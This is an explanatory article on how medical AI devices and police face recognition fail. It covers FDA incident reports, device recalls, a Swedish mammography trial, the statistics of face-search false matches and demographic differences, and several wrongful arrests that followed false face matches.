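Manufacturers in the United States must report deaths, injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals have similar duties, and patients and doctors can send reports voluntarily. Researchers searching the FDA's public database for January 2015 to October 2021 found 266 reports about 25 devices with machine learning, mostly for imaging. Of the 266 reports, 43 described harm to a patient.

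| Harm | Reports |
|---|---|
| Extra exposure to X-rays, mostly from repeated scans | 23 |
| Moving machinery or an electric shock | 6 |
| Radiotherapy in the wrong place or at too high a dose | 5 |
| Misplaced surgical screws or biopsy markers | 3 |
| Death | 2 |
| Other, such as low blood sugar or a delay in seeking care | 4 |

Few of these reports seem to describe a trained model misreading a patient's scan. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, and most of those were about mechanical faults and other breakdowns. Only 25 of the 266 listed an algorithm error as the main problem. Eighteen reports were about mistakes in how people used a device, and 10 of those (56%) described harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports (13%) about faults in the device itself.

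Three of the incidents come closest to an injury caused by unfamiliar inputs. In the first, an ultrasound scan failed to show a serious leak in a patient's heart valve, and the patient later died. The user had chosen their own imaging settings instead of the manufacturer's, which hid the signs of the leak. The settings had changed the input, as a distribution shift does, but the signs may have been invisible to a human as well, in which case no trained model was to blame. It is also unknown how much the delay in treatment mattered. (The other reported death involved software that calculates insulin doses. It came from an anonymous report, and the manufacturer could not confirm the events.)

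In the second incident, a program used a heart attack patient's CT scan to estimate blood flow through the heart's arteries, and found no serious restriction. A second analysis did find one, and the patient had an emergency procedure. The first result was a diagnostic error, but the report doesn't say whether it affected the patient's care.

The third involved heart tracings rather than images. Five people having heart attacks used a home monitor that classified their heart rhythm as normal, and at least one put off seeking help. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. A person's rhythm can be normal during a heart attack, so the readings may well have been correct, but the users took them to mean that nothing was wrong with their hearts.

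The database is limited evidence of what caused the incidents, because manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports, about their own products, and outsiders couldn't verify the accounts. It also can't be used to work out how common injuries are, because many incidents go unreported and there is no count of how often people used each device.

### What recalls add

A company may recall a faulty device to correct it or withdraw it. A research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Reuters summarised the letter in an investigation that appears in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

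Makers of most AI medical devices don't have to test them on patients before selling them in the United States. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) examined whether devices with less clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled. They followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that companies had recalled 43 (4.8%), half of those within 458 days.

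At any given time, devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of recall of those with published studies. The 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference or a slightly lower risk. The estimate is too uncertain to support the paper's conclusion that missing evidence goes with a higher chance of recall.

A recall is also weak evidence of distribution shift, because companies recall devices for many kinds of fault. Ren and colleagues examined problems that included temperature and labelling.

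### TruDi and the fetal ultrasound report

The most serious allegations about AI in a medical device concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. In the roughly three years before the announcement, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. According to a Reuters investigation published in Tuoi Tre News, the FDA has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for an instrument inside a patient's head.

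The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the injuries. Surgeons may have used TruDi much more often in the later period, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The agency cautions that such reports can't establish cause on their own. Acclarent described the AI as identifying parts of a patient's anatomy and planning the shortest path between two points. TruDi may use a separate function to show where an instrument is, so even a proven location error might not have come from the AI.

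Two patients who had strokes after their operations are suing in Texas. Erin Ralph had surgery in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Both allege that the system's AI contributed to damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. The same surgeon performed both operations. Fernihough's suit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the system. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

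Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injuries. Both lawsuits were ongoing in February 2026. A ruling that the AI was at fault would not by itself show that it failed because these patients were unlike its training data, since a programming error could also send a surgeon to the wrong place.

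The allegation about fetal ultrasound is less serious. A report to the FDA in June 2025 claimed that Sonio Detect, a program that helps analyse fetal images, was labelling body parts wrongly, but did not claim that anyone had been harmed. Samsung Medison, which owns the program, says that the report doesn't indicate a safety issue and that the FDA has not asked for any action. If the report is accurate, the program made errors in clinical use, but the cause could be anything from a learned shortcut to a software bug.

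Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports sent to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products. At least 115 of the reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. It is unclear how many describe real AI errors. Medtronic, for example, reviewed 16 reports that its heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one event.

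### Why such an injury is hard to trace

Clinics can detect false alarms much sooner than missed diagnoses. The London team noticed the excess recalls in about two weeks, without knowing which women had cancer. A woman whose cancer the software missed gets a normal result, and may learn of the cancer only when she feels a lump or attends her next screening, which in the UK is three years later. Kelly and colleagues had to follow women for 39 months to count the cancers in their stored mammograms. By then, a clinic may have changed both its AI program and its X-ray machines.

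Misses are also rare enough to go unnoticed in the statistics. Screening found 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in London. If a program's sensitivity fell by ten percentage points, it would miss only about seven more cancers in a group of that size, spread over 12 sites.

When a missed diagnosis does come to light, it appears in the record as the doctor's error, because the doctor signs the report and the approved instructions for AI devices generally leave the doctor responsible for the diagnosis. An investigator who finds that a radiologist overlooked a tumour may accept that as the explanation and not ask whether software had suggested that the scan was normal. In reports to the FDA, manufacturers have likewise attributed some incidents to user error and said that the device worked as designed.

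Even thorough investigators would struggle to show that distribution shift caused a particular patient's missed diagnosis. A program might miss 10 of every 100 cancers at the hospital where it was trained and 20 of every 100 at a new one. If the shift only adds misses, the program would have missed 10 of those 20 cancers anyway, so the chance that the shift caused any particular miss is 50%. That is just short of "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in a civil court.

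If the clinic had kept the necessary data, an investigator could get better evidence by recreating the scan as the old equipment would have made it and running the program again. The investigator would still have to show that the doctor would have acted on a correct suggestion and that earlier treatment would have helped the patient.

### A trial in which AI support worked well

Randomised trials do not require tracing individual cases, because they compare outcomes between large groups of patients. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

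*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years. Harm from missed diagnoses should show up in this number.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
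|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the difference in the first row as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). In earlier results from the trial, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

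MASAI is much stronger evidence about patients than the FDA reports, and it shows that a screening programme can use AI without a large increase in missed cancers. But it tested one arrangement in one country, with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram. The results from Scotland and London show that a service with different X-ray machines can't assume the same software and threshold will work as well.

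Some patients can fare worse even when the overall result is good. Kelly and colleagues used their stored UK mammograms to simulate replacing the second human reader with Google's system. One reader with the AI found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two readers had found, 35 of them high-risk. Researchers can't identify women like those 40 from MASAI's data, because each woman's mammogram was read either with AI or without it, not both ways.

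## How a face search works, and why it returns the wrong person

A model that reads medical scans chooses among findings it learned in training, but a face search has to recognise people whose faces were probably not in its training data. It relies on what the network learned from telling other people apart, which may not work on a blurred photograph or on groups of people who were rare in the training data. A search of millions of faces can also return the wrong person when there is no distribution shift.

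### From a photograph to a score

The software first finds the faces in an image and locates points such as the eyes. It then rotates, scales and crops each face so that these points fall in standard positions. Errors at this stage affect everything that follows. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that UK police use to search their national database. In some cases, a small face in the background led to a false match. The laboratory also marked the eyes by hand on 28 images that had given odd results.

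A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, often a list of 512 numbers. Developers commonly train the network to name the people in a large collection of photographs, with several of each person. To do this well, it must give similar embeddings to two pictures of one person in different light, and different embeddings to two people who look alike. After training, the developers discard the part that names people and keep the part that produces embeddings, which can take any face as input.

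The software calculates embeddings for the whole gallery in advance. It usually compares the probe's embedding a with a gallery embedding b by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the probe's embedding was (0.8, 0.6, 0). A gallery photograph with (0.6, 0.8, 0) would score 0.96, and one with (0, 0.6, 0.8) would score 0.36.

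A score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that the two pictures show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading scores as probabilities. Developers use different scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, so a threshold chosen for one product may be useless for another. For example, Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex Police had said it would set its threshold at "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the figure came from tests of another company's algorithm.

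### Checking one identity or searching a gallery

A passport gate checks one claimed identity by comparing the traveller's face with the passport photograph, and it accepts the traveller if the score reaches the threshold. The false match rate is how often such a system accepts two different people as the same person.

A search compares the probe with everyone in the gallery, so it needs two other measures. The hit rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return somebody.

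The software can either return only the faces that score above a threshold or list the most similar faces whatever their scores. NIST considers a list without a threshold appropriate for police investigations, where people review the candidates. It recommends a threshold for uses such as boarding an aircraft, where false matches must be rare and staff seldom intervene.

Without a threshold, face search software returns a list of candidates even if the offender is not in the gallery, with the most similar stranger at the top. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in a gallery of about 180,000 images. Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of them, but in searches for people who were not in the gallery, every candidate would have been wrong.

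A face search system can have a high hit rate and still return only wrong candidates in many searches. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), UK police run about 25,000 searches a month on around 19 million custody photographs, and the algorithm finds the true match in over 99% of searches where the gallery contains it. Suppose the offender is missing from the gallery in 40% of searches. Without a similarity threshold, 10,000 searches a month would return only wrong candidates, and the 99% figure would not change.

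### False matches from numbers alone

If the false match rate is m and the gallery contains N people who are not the person in the probe, the expected number of false matches is N × m. The chance of at least one, if the comparisons are independent, is:

1 − (1 − m)^N

NIST's test of one-to-one comparison uses a default false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At that rate, a passport gate would let through one impostor in a million. The table shows what the same rate means for a search.

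| People in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A gallery of ten million would give about ten false matches for each probe even without a distribution shift, that is, even if the photographs were like those used in testing and the network were just as accurate on them.

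Real galleries don't follow the formula exactly. NIST measures the false match rate on pairs of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity, who look more alike than random pairs, so a mixed gallery should give fewer than ten false matches. Galleries also contain relatives. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but comparing them gave scores in the typical range for two pictures of one person.

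Tests of Apollo 4, Corsight's program for comparing people passing a camera with a watchlist, show the effect of gallery size. Biometric Update reports that the National Physical Laboratory found one false alarm per 5,700 faces with 18,000 images on the watchlist, and one per 57,000 with 1,800. The hit rate was 89% in both cases. The false alarm rates imply a false match in about one in 100 million comparisons, a hundred times stricter than NIST's default. At that rate, about one search in six of a gallery of 19 million would still return a false match.

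As with scan readers, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses. The table shows the National Physical Laboratory's results for the Cognitec software with its gallery of 180,000, converted to errors per 1,000 searches.

| Threshold | Misses, when the person is in the gallery | False alarms, when the person is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
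| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

At 0.85 the trade-off looks excellent in the test, but the police gallery is about a hundred times larger. If false matches grew in proportion, the false alarm rate would rise from 0.2% to roughly 19%. The true figure is probably lower, because the test gallery had equal numbers from six groups, while most arrests in England and Wales are of White men, for whom this software gives few false alarms.

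The threshold also determines how many leads detectives get. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained about a more accurate version of the national system because it produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the less accurate one.

### Blurred, angled and old photographs

The network produces an embedding for a poor image just as it does for a good one. Suppose a clear picture of an offender scores 0.80 against the offender's mugshot and 0.55 against the most similar stranger. Blurring removes much of the detail that distinguishes the two people, so a blurred picture might score 0.50 against the offender's mugshot and 0.52 against the stranger. A search with a threshold of 0.60 would then return nobody, while a search without a threshold would put the stranger at the top of the list.

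NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, which covers algorithms submitted in November 2018, used frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam photographs and "wild" images taken without the subject's cooperation. William Crumpler's *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems – and Why Does It Matter?* (2020), an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that one leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1% with good mugshots to 9.3% with wild images. In an earlier NIST test on video from a sports venue, leading algorithms identified between 36% and 87% of people, depending on where the camera was.

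These figures are old, and algorithms have improved since, but success with mugshots still may not carry over to other images. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in February 2023, Idemia had the best result for mugshots, 99.88% with 12 million faces, while CloudWalk led on profile views and SenseTime on webcam pictures.

Faces also change with age, and algorithms miss more people as the time between two photographs grows (NIST, 2021). In the same edition, NIST removed some pictures that had been included in the mugshot tests by mistake, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject. This lowered every algorithm's miss rate, so part of the measured error had come from errors in the test set.

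The Home Office's figure of over 99% comes from a National Physical Laboratory test that used good photographs. The probes were in focus, the eyes were visible and about 200 pixels apart, and many of the volunteers faced the camera directly. Police probes, by contrast, come from security cameras, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. The test is therefore closer to internal than to external validation, and the laboratory notes that the threshold may need adjusting when image quality changes.

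Two tests of Corsight's software suggest how much the setting can affect its hit rate. The National Physical Laboratory measured a hit rate of 89% on recorded footage at a threshold of 55. University of Cambridge researchers measured 50.7% at the same threshold in a live test in Chelmsford, where 188 actors walked past police vans with working cameras (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The tests had different participants and watchlists, so image quality may not explain the whole gap. But Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that both studies found that environmental conditions affected the hit rate.

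### Differences between groups

Many discussions of bias in face recognition begin with *Gender Shades* (2018), which found that commercial systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. It tested gender classification, in which software labels a face as male or female, rather than identification, so its error rates can't be applied to face searches. The study prompted NIST to examine identification, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

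Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*, published by NIST in December 2019, covered 189 algorithms. False match rates often differed by a factor of 100 between countries of birth. They were highest for people from East Asia, West Africa and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces.

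The exception suggests that training data matter, since developers in China probably had many more East Asian faces to train on. A network trained to name people only has to tell apart the people in its training collection. If few of them are East Asian women, it can do well with features that barely distinguish one East Asian woman from another, and their embeddings will lie close together. This explanation is plausible, but NIST could not test it because developers submit their algorithms as compiled programs whose workings it cannot see.

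Gallery size also affects comparisons between groups. In an example from NIST's 2025 explanation, an algorithm's false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches occur within a group, dividing each group's rate by its number of women in the gallery gives a false match rate per comparison about 60 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and about 50 times higher for West African women. So most of the difference between East Asian and West African women came from gallery size, while the large gap between both groups and Eastern European women came from the algorithm. This correction is rough because some people had more pictures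 in the gallery than others.

The National Physical Laboratory avoided this complication by testing the Cognitec software with a balanced gallery. The table shows false alarm rates at a threshold of 0.8 and hit rates at 0.9, where no group had any false alarms.

| Group | False alarms at 0.8 | Hits at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
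| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, because it can't adjust to the person in the picture. If one group's scores are all higher, that group gets more hits and more false alarms. This may partly explain the results for Asian men, but not those for Black women, who had about a hundred times as many false alarms as White women without a higher hit rate. The software must have been worse at telling Black women apart.

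False alarms can harm people in the gallery, who may become suspects, rather than the person in the probe. To see which groups they would come from, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match arrest numbers in England and Wales, then counted who came first on the list when the person in the probe was not in the gallery. The first column of the table shows each group's share of arrests among these six groups, and the other columns show its share of the wrong candidates in first place.

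| Group | Arrests | Wrong candidates, no threshold | Wrong candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

With the threshold, the mix of wrong candidates matched the arrest figures less closely, but every group was better protected because only 13% of these searches returned anybody. In 100 searches, the number of White men wrongly ranked first would fall from 47 to about 4, and the number of Asian men from 19 to between 3 and 4. The laboratory points out that the mix of people in the probes can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does. A real police gallery isn't balanced, so the figures would be different there.

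This test used a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has updated several times since. The results apply to what British police were using in 2025, not to the best software they could have bought.

### Whether balanced training data closes the gap

Training on equal numbers of people from each group does not necessarily make face recognition equally accurate for all of them. In *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained networks on collections with seven different proportions of men and women. The networks trained on equal proportions were not equally accurate for both sexes, and the gap was smallest when the training set contained more pictures of men than of women.

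Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) found a similar result for race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. Networks trained only on African faces showed less bias than networks trained on a balanced collection. A network can become less biased without becoming more accurate, since its results can even out when it does worse on the group it used to recognise best. Both studies show that the training mix affects the gap between groups, but a developer can't assume that equal numbers will remove it.

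### The pause in Essex

Essex Police began using Corsight's software on the streets in August 2024 and paused its use after 26 August 2025. The pause became public only in March 2026, when the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published an audit. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) attributes the pause to "potential accuracy and bias risks" that the force had identified.

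The Cambridge study found that the software was significantly more likely to correctly identify Black people on the watchlist than people on it from other ethnic groups. This is a difference in hits rather than false alarms. Wilding and Booth mention overtraining on Black faces as a possible cause, whereas the usual complaint is that training data contain too few of them.

The National Physical Laboratory's test of the same software found a difference in the same direction, with hit rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for White men, but it was not statistically significant. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, none of the demographic differences at thresholds of 55 and 63 were statistically significant. However, the laboratory's standard dataset has only 51 Black men and 86 White men, so a test could easily miss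 a real difference of eight percentage points.

Accounts of the evidence on false alarms conflict. Essex Police says neither study found that the software misidentifies any group disproportionately. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, compared with one in four participants overall, and that the researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each error had a one-in-four chance of involving a Black participant, four or more of the six would do so about 4% of the time. Six errors are too few to settle the question, but they are a reason to keep recording errors by group.

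The force kept its threshold at 55. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser had told it that a higher setting would miss too many offenders, and that the extra identifications from lowering it to 51 were not necessarily worth the extra false alarms. Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement of no false matches in scans of 353,000 faces. At the National Physical Laboratory's rate for a watchlist of 1,800, that many scans would have produced about six false matches. A shorter watchlist might explain the better result. Poorer images on the street might also explain it, because they lower every score and so reduce both false alarms and hits. The low hit rate in Chelmsford seems to support this second explanation.

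### A share of faces or a share of alerts

In 2026, police in Western Australia tested live face recognition from marked vehicles. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* quotes the force's interim figures of eight incorrect alerts in more than 905,000 scans, or 0.0009%. But the cameras had produced only 209 alerts, so 3.8% of the alerts were wrong. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final figures. The table compares them with figures for London's Metropolitan Police from POST, the UK Parliament's science research office.

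| Deployment | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, interim | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, final | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| London, 2024–25 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |

A passer-by's chance of being picked out by mistake is the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert. An officer looking at an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which is thousands of times larger because almost no one who passes the camera is on the watchlist.

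The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many people on the watchlist pass the cameras. The system in Western Australia produced about twice as many false alerts per face scanned as London's, but the share of its alerts that were false was about six times as high. Most of that difference comes from London's cameras producing roughly three times as many correct alerts per face. A system with a fixed false alarm rate will therefore seem less accurate to officers who use it where few wanted people go.

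A national requirement limits British police to fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. At one per 1,000, the 1,380,882 scans in Western Australia would have produced about 1,381 wrong alerts alongside 283 correct ones, so more than four in five alerts would have been wrong.

Neither percentage includes the people on the list whom the cameras missed. Counting them requires knowing which people on the list walked past, so the Cambridge researchers hired actors.

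### The case for the best current systems

Suppliers and police have good evidence that live systems now rarely raise false alarms. In 2024–25, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts were correct. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported that only eight of 42 matches were correct in six early Metropolitan Police deployments, although the force criticised the study's findings.

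The best algorithms also do well with very large galleries. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its latest algorithm had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with 12 million people in the gallery. The company also says that it is in the top tier for equal false alarm rates and that it has cut errors in a test with visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no figures for how often the algorithm is wrong.

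The success of live systems is little evidence of how well searches of the national database work, because those searches involve far more comparisons. Live cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024, according to POST. If every watchlist had 10,000 people on it, that would make 46 billion comparisons. The national database is searched 25,000 times a month against 19 million photographs, which makes 5.7 trillion comparisons a year, often with worse pictures.

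The Home Office has bought a new algorithm for these searches that it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must also compare the faces to catch wrong candidates, and police are supposed to find other evidence before they act.

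## From a false face match to a wrongful arrest

Many US police forces, like British ones, require officers to treat a face search as a lead and find other evidence before they arrest anyone. Robert Dillon, from Fort Myers, Florida, spent a night in jail in August 2024 after officers relied on a search that had picked the wrong man. They accused him of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant in a city he says he had never visited.

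The fullest account of the case is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group whose lawyers represent Dillon in a lawsuit against the city of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the Jacksonville sheriff. The complaint gives one side's allegations, but it quotes police notes and the warrant application on several important points.

### Robert Dillon, from camera image to release

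On 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day, an officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. In the photos, the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images of the suspect to neighbouring forces. The ACLU believes these were the phone photos.

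A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the images through a face search. According to O'Connell's notes, the sergeant reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features". The number was a similarity score, not a probability. The ACLU alleges that the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the search returned or how they scored.

The ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* identifies the software as the statewide system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. In 2022 that system held more than 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driving licence photographs. At a rate of one false match per million comparisons, a search of that many images would return about 38 false matches.

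O'Connell had several reasons to doubt the lead. The restaurant's manager had told him the suspect was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. Number plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the time of the incident. Dillon told him by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the ACLU, O'Connell left all of this out of the warrant application. The suspect had apparently ordered his food in advance, which may have left an account or payment record. The ACLU believes police never asked for it.

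Police showed six photographs to the manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The manager had worked on the night of the incident but had been too busy to see or hear everything the man did. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The warrant application included the manager's choice alongside the face match, and a judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024.

A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. Dillon got out the next day by borrowing money and pledging the title to his truck. He could not work for about a month, in what the ACLU describes as the most lucrative part of the crab season, and fell behind on his rent. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, after his lawyer gave them evidence that Dillon had been at work on the day of the incident, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). The complaint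 gives the time between arrest and dismissal as 69 days, but its own dates are 59 days apart. His mugshot remained online after the case ended.

### How a line-up can repeat the software's mistake

The face search had determined whose photograph the manager would see, so her choice did not independently confirm the match. Suppose the offender is not in the gallery. The search returns a stranger who looks like him, and police place the stranger's photograph among five "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent. They choose fillers who resemble the stranger, since he is now the suspect. The fillers therefore resemble the offender only indirectly, and the stranger is likely to look more like him than they do. A witness with a good memory of the offender may pick the stranger because of the same resemblance that led the software to return him.

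The value of an identification depends on how often witnesses would pick an innocent suspect. If p is the chance that the suspect is guilty before the line-up, g is how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect, and i is how often they pick an innocent one, then the chance of guilt after an identification is:

pg / [pg + (1 − p)i]

As an invented example, suppose the chance that the suspect is guilty before the line-up (p) is 30%, and witnesses would pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time (g). If they would pick an innocent suspect only 5% of the time, an identification raises the chance of guilt to 84%. If the suspect looks so much like the culprit that witnesses would pick him 40% of the time even if he were innocent, an identification raises it only to 39%. A detective who treats the second line-up like the first will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

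According to the ACLU, witnesses wrongly identified someone from photographs in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it knew of. That share doesn't measure how often such line-ups mislead witnesses, because when a witness rejects the lookalike, police may drop the lead, and the case then never reaches the ACLU's list.

In Robert Williams's case in Detroit, the witness never saw the thief in person. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), somebody stole watches from a Shinola shop in October 2018. The camera footage was dark, and the thief's hat obscured his face. A face search returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Detectives then showed a line-up to a security consultant who had watched the same footage, knew that the lead came from face recognition, and looked at a still while she chose. She was repeating the software's comparison of a poor image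 with Williams's face, so her choice added no evidence about who had been in the shop.

### How often trained reviewers choose the wrong face

Before a line-up, someone usually has to decide whether any of the candidates is the person in the probe. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (David White and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people do this, using candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults, and passport officers who used the system at work did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

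The ACLU gives a similar figure, an average error rate of about 30% for professional examiners on simulated searches. Errors in the passport experiment included missing the right person as well as picking a wrong one, so these are not rates of false identification. Passport photos are also clearer than most security footage, and police reviewers may have information about a case that the volunteers lacked.

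Review matters most when the offender is not in the gallery, because the reviewer must then reject every candidate. If the offender were missing in 40% of searches, and reviewers accepted a candidate in 30% of those, 12% of all searches would produce a false lead. The candidates are also unusually hard to reject, since the software has already picked the most similar faces. A high score may make rejecting them even harder through automation bias.

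### Six arrests compared

The table compares Dillon's arrest with five others. "Other evidence" means what police are known to have had besides the match.

| Person | Image | Other evidence | Time held | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Dark shop footage, face obscured by a hat | Line-up shown to a consultant who had not seen the thief | About 30 hours | $300,000 settlement |
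| Porcha Woodruff | Petrol station video | Line-up shown to the victim | 10 hours | Charges dropped, lawsuit dismissed |
| Angela Lipps | Surveillance video of a bank fraud | Officer's comparison with her licence photograph and social media | 146 to 176 days | Charges dismissed, lawsuit filed |
| Jalil Richardson | Car park footage | Line-up shown to the witness and his brother | 86 days | Charges dropped |
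| Robert Dillon | Probably phone pictures of a screen | Line-up shown to the restaurant manager | Overnight | Charges dropped, lawsuit filed |
| Kimberlee Williams | Unknown | Unknown | Six months, according to her lawyers | Charges dismissed |

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft in January 2020 in front of his wife and children. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face match, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU's lawyers say he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. Police also had a number plate from other thefts they linked to the same thief, and it had no connection to Williams.

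Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in February 2023 over a carjacking. *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Michigan Public, describes how police ran a face recognition search on video from a petrol station and put a file photograph of her in a line-up, where the carjacking victim picked her. According to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in support of her lawsuit, the investigating officer realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody. Seeing her before applying for the warrant might have prevented the arrest.

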